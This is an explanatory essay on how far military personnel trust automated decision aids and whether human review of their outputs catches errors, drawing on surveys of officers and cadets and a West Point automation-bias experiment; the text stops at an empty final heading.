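# Military Trust in Automated Judgment and the Reality of Human Oversight

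## What does it mean for a soldier to trust a machine, and for oversight to be real?

Human oversight of military automation means that a person reviews what an automated system recommends or does and has the power to stop it. The systems range from autopilots and air defence batteries, which armed forces have run for decades, to newer software that sifts sensor data and proposes targets. Armed forces usually say that a human stays responsible for the result, though the wording varies between official policies. Whether the person at the console catches the system's mistakes is a separate, empirical question. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Most of the published military evidence is American, with some from Britain, Australia, Finland, Belgium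 and Israel.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get them wrong

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though ordinary speech often calls both "trust". Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system that could fail them, and researchers measure it by asking people. Reliance means acting on the system's output, which researchers can observe. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes trust as part of a chain: beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all interfere. An operator may trust an automatic mode and still leave it off because switching it on takes longer than doing the job by hand. A soldier may also think poorly of a system yet approve everything it proposes because the queue is long and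 she has no other way to clear it.

Research does not always distinguish between the two. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review of trust in military human-machine teams, describes studies that measure trust by questionnaire, by whether people take the system's advice, and by recordings of brain activity. A report that trust went up could therefore refer to any of these measures.

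Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also want trust to be specific to a particular function or mode rather than placed in the machine as a whole. Kahn gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude more dependably than they can. They still watch the sequence closely. The pilots trust one function almost completely for a few seconds, which has no bearing on how far they should trust, say, a target-recognition aid.

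Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both. An automated warning indicated an engine fire while every other engine reading was normal, and all 25 shut the engine down. The experimenters also planted wrong data, such as a misloaded altitude clearance. The pilots missed these errors and other automation failures 55 percent of the time.

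*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an earlier simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent complied. Some of them might have made the same mistake without automation, which is why a comparison group matters. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made it, so the automation can account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. The paper also narrows the term "automation bias" to cases where the person had contrary evidence within reach and time to consult it. That distinction matters a great deal when a commander has to choose between retraining the operator and redesigning the job, but it makes no difference to a count of the errors that got through.

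The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice when it is right. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the classic demonstration. In its first study, 361 people forecast how well business students had done, using the students' application files. Beforehand, some saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results, some saw the results for their own forecasts, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would decide a cash bonus. Across five studies of this kind, people who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less willing to choose it, even when they had just seen it outperform the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

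The participants were laboratory volunteers and online workers with a few dollars at stake, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how a gun crew would behave. The pattern still matters, because a reviewer can look admirably sceptical while rejecting good advice.

### Where the person stands

A system with a human in the loop acts only when a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes American air defence systems that offer both as settings. In one mode, the computer ranks the threats and a crew member has to fire. In the other, the computer fires and a crew member can only halt it. The setting determines who has to act, but not how carefully they think beforehand. A researcher concluded about the US Army's Patriot missile that a semi-automatic weapon with a poorly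 trained crew is in effect an automatic one.

A decision-support system is software that identifies, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. This includes software that produces target nominations (proposals to attack a given person or object). Such a system has a human in the loop by design, but that gives limited reassurance. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, points out that the software has already selected the data it treats as relevant, and drawn inferences from them, before any suggestion reaches the screen. The paper advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is running on its own, and to design the oversight accordingly.

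### What a reviewer needs

Real oversight is human review that detects and stops the system's errors at a useful rate. Nominal oversight exists on paper but stops almost none of them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by its results, specifically how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Rule-makers have tended to leave the standard vague. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, nearly all of them about civil government. Seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of them defined the word.

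*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosophy of moral responsibility to identify four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For someone at a military console, this means having the authority to refuse, information independent of the machine, time, skill, and no penalty for refusing. A ministry can write all five into a regulation, but whether they exist in practice depends on oversight culture, meaning the shared habits, training, incentives and expectations that govern when people in a unit question a machine.

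A person can have formal authority to override a machine without being free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort the unemployed into three categories of support, and advisers could formally override it. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. Sterz and colleagues use the word "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, and a superior's disapproval can turn a working override into one. The risk may be greater in an army, which has more superiors than a job centre. People who cannot refuse may also have little reason to find out whether they should. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

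The EDPS notes that operators may let a recommendation stand because they fear the consequences if they override it and it later proves correct. This fear can deter them even when no order forbids an override, and a few critical remarks at a debriefing are enough to create it.

Reviewers need independent information because looking again at the same evidence adds little. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which the machine advises a person, with one in which person and machine judge separately and a second person breaks any tie. The second arrangement was more accurate. If all three judges are right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the combination is right about 90 percent of the time. If the software misjudged a misleading video feed and the reviewer has only that feed, their errors are no longer unrelated and most of the gain disappears. An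 explanation from the machine does not replace independent information. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians whose choice of treatment got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation. A soldier can get independent information by calling another unit, but whether that is seen as careful or slow depends on the culture.

Oversight also takes time, which organisations can take away without changing the rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the standing threats to oversight. Armed forces have better reasons than a welfare agency to value speed, since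 a slow response to an incoming missile can kill the crew. But people who learn to act fast against missiles can easily carry that habit over to decisions that could have waited an hour.

Skill is the hardest of the five to supply. Organisations often install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out this irony in 1983, and it remains unresolved. Experience does not guarantee the skill to catch errors. In the experiment with 25 pilots, the more experienced ones were less likely to detect the automation's failures. People who work with a reliable machine for years mostly learn that it is reliable. What they practise in training determines whether they also learn what its failures look like.

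Green doubts that any of this is enough. American judges have full authority to depart from algorithmic risk scores, and they use it, often to detain defendants whom the algorithm would release. London police officers, who were equally free to disagree, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green concludes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before adopting an algorithm that depends on it. Kahn is more hopeful about armed forces, because they control their users' training, doctrine and testing to a degree few civilian bodies can match. She establishes that armed forces have the means to make oversight work, but somebody still has to count the errors that reviewers catch to find out whether they have succeeded.

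### A thousand nominations

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewer A rejects 60 of the wrong targets and 20 of the right ones. Reviewer B rejects 8 percent of all the targets at random, or 8 wrong ones and 72 right ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations approved | 920 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations stopped, of 100 | 60 | 8 | 0 |
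| Right nominations refused, of 900 | 20 | 72 | 0 |
| Wrong share of those approved | 4.3% | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 940 | 836 | 900 |

Both reviewers approve 920 nominations and reject 80, so an auditor who looked only at approval rates would judge them equally diligent. Yet the error rate among the nominations B approves is the same as it was before review, and B makes fewer correct decisions than if every nomination had simply been approved. Asking the reviewers how much they trust the system would not help, since both could honestly give the same answer. An auditor could tell them apart by measuring the share of errors each one catches and the share of correct nominations each one rejects.

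*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this kind of task with signal detection theory, a standard account of how people distinguish signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity (how well a reviewer tells errors from good outputs) from response bias (how readily the reviewer objects on a given amount of evidence). Sensitivity, written d′, is z(share of wrong nominations refused) − z(share of right nominations refused), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. Reviewer A scores z(0.60) − z(0.022), or about 2.3. Reviewer B refuses 8 percent of wrong and right nominations alike, so scores zero.

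Suppose A moves to a unit where refusals bring trouble. She can still spot errors as well as before, with d′ at 2.3, but she objects only when she is nearly sure. If she now stops 30 wrong nominations instead of 60, the formula implies that she refuses only about two right ones, and her approvals rise to roughly 968. She is half as effective as a safeguard, and a course in spotting errors would not address the cause. In a unit that welcomed objections, she might stop 80 wrong nominations but refuse about 70 right ones. Whether stopping 20 more errors than in her original unit is worth losing 50 more good nominations depends on how much worse a wrong attack is than a missed one, which statistics cannot settle. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises research on human-AI decisions for evaluations that report only accuracy and agreement with the machine, because these measures do not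 show how much evidence people required before deciding.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The calculations above require knowing which nominations were wrong, and a working unit rarely knows this. Experimenters do, because they planted the errors themselves. Experiments are therefore the best source on whether people catch mistakes, and on how much good advice they reject in the process. But the task is artificial, since nobody dies, no commander is waiting, and participants may suspect a trick.

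Surveys reach far more officers than any simulator can, but they record attitudes, such as what people say they would accept, from which system and under whose control. Lee and See identify other factors, including workload and time, that can affect whether officers act on those attitudes at a console. Fieldwork, in which a researcher watches or interviews people who do the job, captures practice, including remarks at debriefings that a questionnaire would miss. But the fieldworker seldom knows which of the approved nominations were wrong, and sees only what the unit allows.

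Accident inquiries have the richest detail, often down to the second, but they cover only failures, because nobody convenes a board when a sergeant catches an error. An inquiry can therefore show how a check failed, but not how often it works. An investigation of one of the 40 wrong nominations that A let through could read exactly like an investigation of one of the 92 that B let through.

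## What do officers and cadets say about trusting military AI?

Researchers have surveyed few military personnel about AI. *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025) says there is still limited evidence on how algorithmic combat affects military personnel. The best-documented surveys come from the United States, Australia and Finland, and all the respondents were officers or were training to become officers.

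*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the most detailed of these surveys. In October 2023, Lushenko, a US Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the US military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he says he received nearly 100 usable responses. He cautions that this was a convenience sample (people he could reach, not a random draw) and does not represent the US military as a whole, or even the Army and Navy.

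### How the experiment worked

In a conjoint experiment, the researcher describes something as a bundle of features, varies all the features at random, and works out from people's ratings how much each one matters. Lushenko's officers read about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. They then saw nine features of the technology:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
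- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulates it, if anyone
- which other country uses it

Each officer rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust) for each of nine random combinations, so fewer than 100 people produced more than 800 ratings.

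Because the features were randomized, scenarios with maximum precision had, on average, the same mix of purposes, casualties and regulation as those with moderate precision. A gap in trust between the two groups should therefore come from precision, apart from some random noise. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust averaged 0.70 across the scenarios with maximum precision and 0.59 across those with moderate precision. Statisticians call these averages marginal means. The difference of 0.11 is an average marginal component effect, which is how much trust changes, on average, when one feature switches and everything else varies freely.

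The design also gives officers less chance to pick the answer that looks best, because nine things change at once and they cannot easily tell which one the researcher cares about. However, some combinations are strange. For instance, a communications relay might have killed civilians. Lushenko also showed each officer one scenario twice, before and after the nine tasks, and the two answers agreed 87 percent of the time.

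### What raised and lowered trust

The table gives the main averages, along with what they come to on the five-point scale that the officers actually used.

| Feature of the system | Average trust, 0 to 1 | On the scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Used for intelligence collection | 0.68 | 3.7 |
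| Used for protection | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| US regulation | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 | 3.3 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 | 2.9 |

Most of these differences are modest. Going from moderate to maximum precision raised trust by less than half a point out of five. Civilian deaths mattered far more. Going from the lowest level of deaths to the highest cut trust by 0.31, or about a point and a quarter, and took the average just below the neutral midpoint. Still, the officers weighed those deaths against other things. One wrote that civilian casualties would be acceptable if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

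Officers trusted systems for intelligence collection about 0.07 more than systems for strikes. Full autonomy reduced trust by about another 0.12 when the system carried out strikes. One officer wanted a strike system to be more than 95 percent accurate if no human could be held accountable.

Lushenko found that officers' trust was highest when person and machine shared control, lower under manual operation, and lowest when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust therefore did not simply rise with human control, and these officers apparently wanted the machine to do some of the work. The score of 0.59 averages over lethal and harmless purposes, and over disastrous and excellent results, so it does not mean that the officers leaned towards trusting autonomous weapons. The experiment is good evidence of which features officers prefer, but much weaker evidence of whether they would accept a particular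 system.

International regulation, which Lushenko emphasizes, raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. American regulation raised it almost as much, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the gain seems to come from having some regulation, regardless of who writes it. Officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI also reported more trust, although that result is statistically weaker. Neither the platform nor the identity of the other country using the technology made a detectable difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

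The article's title refers to the war room, and Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the opening text that officers read described a technology that army forces use in a war, and his Modern War Institute article treats the same survey as a study of trust on the battlefield. He argues that the attitudes carry over between battlefield and strategic decisions, and invites researchers who doubt this to write scenarios explicitly about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, the results are more reliable as evidence about weapons and sensors than about software that advises a general staff.

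### Supporting a system without trusting it

Officers can also support a system they do not trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges, also in October 2023. He randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups each read about AI used at either the tactical or strategic level, with either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a version that specified neither the level nor the type of oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

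Officers responded worst to machine oversight of strategic decisions. Trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group, and support fell by almost the same amount. With human oversight of strategic decisions, trust was still 10.5 percent below the baseline. Oddly, officers supported machine oversight of tactical decisions more than any of the other three arrangements, and significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this arrangement "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body, because the machine directs and people carry out its decisions.

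Lushenko suggests that officers support AI they do not trust because they feel obliged to embrace a way of fighting they would not choose. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, he says more bluntly that senior officers have been "enculturated" to support such capabilities because the military leadership keeps describing AI as decisive. The gap between support and trust is widest for an arrangement in which the machine oversees the people. That fits badly with a more flattering explanation, that officers know the machine will make mistakes and plan to watch it closely, though this explanation would make sense for most military equipment.

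Competition with other countries may also play a part. Officers who believed that foreign adoption of AI forces the United States to follow tended to report more trust in it. In the conjoint experiment, however, naming China or Russia as a user had no effect. Both findings can be right, because Lushenko assigned the rival country at random but could only observe who already believed in an arms race. Officers who believe in one may differ from the rest in many other ways, possibly including education, and more educated officers trusted the technology less.

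The gap matters for oversight because the person who approves a system is usually not the person who has to check its output. The operator receives a system that the chain of command has endorsed and does not see a colonel's private doubts about it.

### What cadets say

In November 2023, Lushenko gave a version of the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers. He reports in the Modern War Institute article that the cadets trusted AI-enhanced technologies more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentify more targets, particularly if the systems contributed most to the mission.

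Age may explain why cadets and colonels answer differently, but the two groups also differ in rank and combat experience, and cadets have spent much less time answering for other people's mistakes. Lushenko himself cites research that found members of Generation Z sceptical of AI, although people often call them "digital natives". Comparing two groups at one point in time cannot separate the effects of age, rank and experience, or show whether the cadets will keep their views once they command others.

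Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined cadets' views more closely in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), starting from the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. According to Lushenko's later summary, the study found that military personnel do not want to hand decisions entirely to machines and distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. In the podcast, he adds that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions.

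Trust produced by training is not necessarily calibrated to how reliable a system is. Sparrow points out in the podcast that people who grow up with a technology may lose their elders' fears because they understand it better, or the fears may have been right and people have stopped noticing. The philosopher Adam Henschke, who also took part, says that knowing how much people trust a machine does not settle how much trust it deserves. A course that raised cadets' trust in good and bad systems alike would score well on a survey of trust but make the cadets worse reviewers.

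### Australia, Finland and Britain

The largest of the surveys outside the United States is Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), which covered more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were between 18 and 24. The researchers described four levels of autonomy and asked respondents whether they would deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots.

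Only 3.3 percent of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human operator controlled every function, and 6 percent when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions on its own. Willingness dropped sharply once the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in a defined area, though 51.7 percent were still willing. Galliott and Wyatt report that a majority would refuse at the fourth level, where the robot could use force independently. But their figures for the individual services average about 47 percent unwilling or somewhat unwilling when weighted by group size, with 41.9 percent in the navy, 48.2 percent in the army and 50 percent in the air force. The rest were willing or unsure.

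The cadets worried most about whether the system would work. More than 86 percent rated targeting accuracy as an important risk, and 83 percent said the same of safety. Loss of human control was important to 75.5 percent, but accountability to only 59.4 percent. Some may have wanted a human involved more to prevent errors than to ensure that someone would answer for the result. The cadets were also strongly drawn to systems that could reduce harm to civilians, allies and their own forces, but fewer than 12 percent thought it important to reduce harm to enemy combatants.

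Galliott and Wyatt also found signs that the word "robot" itself accounted for some of the cadets' reluctance. Twenty-seven respondents were reluctant to deploy with a machine under complete human control, although Australian forces already use remotely operated gun turrets that fit this description. The researchers doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit that had such a turret.

The Finnish evidence is more recent and comes from more experienced people. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on the General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. They received 134 responses, a response rate of 69 percent, so their sample represents its target group much better than the American one does. The officers had served for ten to fifteen years. They rated their agreement with six statements, three of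 them about AI, and about two-thirds also explained their answers in writing.

Many officers objected to the statement that advanced AI could independently manage precisely defined and limited operations, including giving orders to soldiers. They said a person must decide on lethal force and take responsibility for it. Some officers reasoned that a machine could issue the order just as well if the situation left practically no alternative. Others would let AI give orders to autonomous systems but not to people.

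Another statement was about whether respondents could rely directly on a common operational picture (a shared map of where forces are and what they are doing) that an AI system had generated. Many said they could if the system was well tested, had proved reliable in practice, and worked in a way they could understand. That is close to calibrated trust, at least as an aspiration. Others said, in effect, that they could not do so yet.

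Answers changed most clearly over time on whether to restrict AI to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025, most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that restrictions would give an adversary the advantage. The 2023 and 2025 students were different people, so individuals may not have changed their minds. The shift does suggest that reservations can weaken when officers feel threatened, and Finland has a long border with Russia. Turunen and Keinonen had told respondents to assume that the law permitted each proposal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two of the more obvious reasons to object.

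Lushenko cites a 2025 survey by Miron and colleagues of senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. He says it found that they weighed much the same factors as the Americans he studied when considering military AI. But the study's title, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, suggests a different main subject, so it is weak evidence that American attitudes are typical of allied officers.

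None of these findings cover enlisted personnel. Galliott and Wyatt recommended a follow-up study of non-commissioned officers and long-serving soldiers, because they advise junior officers in combat and influence how a unit uses its equipment. Lushenko mentions research on Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI, but says it is not specifically about trust in working alongside machines. The findings above therefore cannot be assumed to apply to Korean conscripts or American sergeants.

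### From answers to conduct

Lushenko's results show that officers do not express uncritical trust in machines when they fill in a questionnaire. He argues that this contradicts scholars who say military personnel defer uncritically to machines, but someone who sincerely describes themselves as sceptical can still accept nine out of ten wrong recommendations at a console.

The scenarios also gave officers information that no operator has when reviewing a target nomination. Officers learned the number of civilian deaths before rating their trust, and this number had the largest effect in the experiment. An operator has to decide before anyone knows the outcome, usually without a reliable figure for the system's precision in that situation. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how a commander might judge a system after a bad strike than of whether anybody would have stopped the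 strike. Lushenko also acknowledges that a questionnaire does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

Most of the war college officers who answered these surveys will rarely operate the systems themselves. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed a group closer to the users, the ground controllers who coordinate air strikes. Senior officers are still worth asking because they influence what the armed forces buy, how they train people to use it, and what happens to a subordinate who refuses a recommendation. Galliott and Wyatt similarly argue that if a lieutenant commanding a platoon distrusts a robot, the soldiers are likely to distrust it too and may leave it behind regardless of doctrine. So these surveys may be better evidence about the future culture of oversight than about the skill of future overseers.

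The answers may not even be an accurate record of attitudes, because they come from people in a hierarchy. Lushenko expects social desirability, the tendency to say what others approve of, to be powerful in armed forces because leaders set the norms. It is hard to say how this skews the answers. An officer who hears generals praise AI may overstate support for it, while one who knows that official policy promises human judgment may overstate the wish for human control. Removing names from the data, as Lushenko did, helps with the fear of being identified, but it does less about views that officers have absorbed from the institution and now hold as their own.

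The wish for human control is the most consistent finding across the three countries, and also the hardest to interpret. Turunen and Keinonen describe officers as wanting a human "in the loop" in one place and "on the loop" in another, although only "in the loop" requires a human's approval. They also argue that when a commander chooses to use an AI-operated weapon, the decision remains with a human. On that reading, an officer's demand for human control could be met even if the officer never reviewed a target.

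There is a further complication, which is my inference from Lushenko's figures rather than his own conclusion.

Officers trusted a system more when a person shared control of it and when an outside body regulated it. If people also check a system less carefully when they trust it more, knowing that others oversee it could make each person less careful. A commander might relax because an operator is watching, while the operator relaxes because the commander approved the system. None of the surveys tested whether this happens.

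A stated preference could still affect conduct in a useful way. A commander who really wants human control can assign more reviewers, allow more time per decision and make sure no one is penalized for refusing. An operator who distrusts the machine may also refuse more of its proposals, though she could refuse more of the right ones as well as the wrong ones.

To find out whether attitudes predict conduct, researchers would have to ask people how much they trust a system, give them its advice with planted errors, and compare each person's stated trust with the errors they caught. The surveys cover only the first step. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, by contrast, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested West Point cadets for automation bias and algorithm aversion in a target-identification experiment.

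## What do military people do when a machine gives them wrong advice?

Unlike the surveys, the West Point experiment recorded what people did after receiving wrong advice. In 2025, its three researchers gave advice containing deliberate errors to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy, which trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education. The public sample came from several countries, so the two groups differed in nationality as well as military status.

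### One trial, step by step

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They learned to look at the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They then practised on five clear pictures, without a time limit, and found out after each one whether they had been right.

Ten real trials followed, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the first five, something obscured part of the aircraft, but a careful viewer could still work out the answer. In the last five, one of the three features could be hidden completely.

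Suppose a cadet looks at the picture and answers "enemy". She then gets a message from a supposed team member identifying the aircraft as friendly. The message attributes this advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It also says that the source has either been extensively tested and trained for these conditions or is still being tested and trained. The cadet then sees her first answer again and gives a final one, either keeping "enemy" or switching to "friendly". In about one trial in nine, she gets no advice and reads that her team cannot reach her, so her first answer stands.

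The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time, whether it came from the AI or the analyst and however well tested the source was said to be. Respondents could not know this in advance.

Answering before they saw the machine's advice probably helped the cadets too. A reviewer of target nominations usually sees the nomination first. People who have already answered may be harder to sway, so the same cadets might follow more wrong advice at a console that showed them the recommendation along with the picture.

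### How often the wrong advice won

The researchers measured automation bias only in the five easier trials, where respondents could check the advice against the picture, and only when the advice came from the AI. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 of these trials (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

Those percentages are low partly because they count all the trials, including those with right advice, in which nobody could have followed wrong advice. A second analysis counted only the trials with wrong advice, and estimated automation bias at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. It also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, but the figures rose because it counted fewer trials. Dividing the cadets' 20 mistakes by half of the 516 trials already gives 7.8 percent. The gap between cadets and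 the public is too large to put down to chance.

Even the second denominator is too big. There are only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicts a cadet only if her first answer was right. If her first answer was wrong, the advice matches it, and keeping that answer does not count as automation bias. The table shows what 100 trials with wrong advice would look like if first answers were as accurate as they were in practice, when cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent.

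| Of 100 trials with wrong AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 77 | 52 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 8 | 18 |
| Still right at the end | 69 | 34 |
| Wrong at the end | 31 | 66 |
| Share of right answers abandoned | 10% | 35% |

This is only an illustration, because the real trials were harder than the practice ones. But it suggests that the cadets' advantage over the public is larger than the published percentages imply, since the cadets gave up about one right answer in ten and the public about one in three.

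For oversight, though, the more important number is how often the cadet's final answer was wrong when the machine was wrong, which was 31 times out of 100. Only 8 of those 31 errors were automation bias. In the other 23 cases, the cadet had misidentified the aircraft without any help, and so could not act as a check on the machine. Using 3.9 percent as the share of machine errors that get past a West Point cadet would therefore understate it by a factor of about eight.

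### Refusing good advice

The researchers also found no real difference in algorithm aversion, which was 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept right advice, and that armed forces may need separate remedies for the two problems. This warning is sensible, because a course that simply made people suspicious of machines would reduce automation bias but leave aversion unchanged or make it worse.

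But the percentages are poor evidence for it. They use the same denominators as before (229 of 516 trials, and 718 of 1,592), and only about half of those trials contained right advice. Taken literally, the percentages would mean that both groups refused about 90 percent of the right advice they received. More likely, the count includes people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

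The paper describes restricting the analysis to advice that contradicted the respondent's first answer, but the reported number of trials does not match that restriction. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier trials in total, and about four-ninths of these, or 524, should have had AI advice. Advice that is right at random contradicts the first answer half the time, so the restriction should have left about 262 trials, but the paper reports 516.

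If this reading is correct, most of the supposed refusals were agreements. The experiment then cannot show how often a mistaken cadet turned down a correction, or support the researchers' other finding that aversion was more common than automation bias. They acknowledge a related problem, which is that a respondent may keep her answer because she is confident in it, not because she distrusts the machine. The advice was right half the time, so a cadet who could identify three aircraft in four by herself lost nothing by ignoring it.

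The two errors may still need separate treatment, but testing this requires an experiment that counts the cases where the person was wrong, the machine was right, and the person had to choose.

### Did military education make the difference?

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better at handling advice. The cadets did have more background in AI than the public, averaging 0.41 against 0.25 on an index from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience.

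Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the source was. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when the source had supposedly had extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Cadets responded almost identically to advice from an AI and advice from a human, which suggests that the experiment measured how they treat advice in general as much as how they treat machines. Cadets also switched much less often than the public in the paper's summary table, but the overall rates there are about twice as high, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, and the paper does not explain why.

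The cadets trusted the advice more when the message said its source had been extensively tested, which the researchers take as a sign of calibrated trust. The advice was no more accurate in those cases, so relying on it more did not help them. Outside the laboratory, a record of testing is a good reason to trust a system if the record is true and the tests resembled the situation at hand.

The case for education is weaker. The experiment covered in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* included no training, despite the headline. Researchers tested each cadet once, at an academy that selects its students carefully, so the results may reflect selection rather than teaching. A better test would compare cadets before and after a course, or give the course to a random half of them.

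The researchers' statistics are also evidence against AI education as the explanation for the cadets' advantage. When their model adjusted for which group a person belonged to, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Trust in AI did not predict it either. This is modest early evidence that stated attitudes do not predict conduct, though the questions were about AI in general and not the source giving the advice. The model covered only 870 trials and could have missed a small effect. But the cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment for AI background, so it probably comes mostly from something the AI background index does not measure.

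One possible explanation is that many of the public, unlike the cadets, could not do the task. A score of 52 percent on a question with two possible answers is about what guessing would produce, even with clear pictures and unlimited time. Some respondents may not have been trying. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern in other fields. Several of the studies that detected automation bias used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found none used experts doing something close to their own job.

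Taking advice is reasonable for a person who is guessing, so it seems harsh to call this a bias. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill and barely reflects effort.

The three-year gap between the surveys is another difficulty. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, so the date should not matter. That is fair for recognising aircraft, but willingness to believe a message from an AI may well have changed between 2022 and 2025.

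Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, was cautious about generalizing the result. He told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but he thinks it offers a guide for training other personnel.

### A little knowledge

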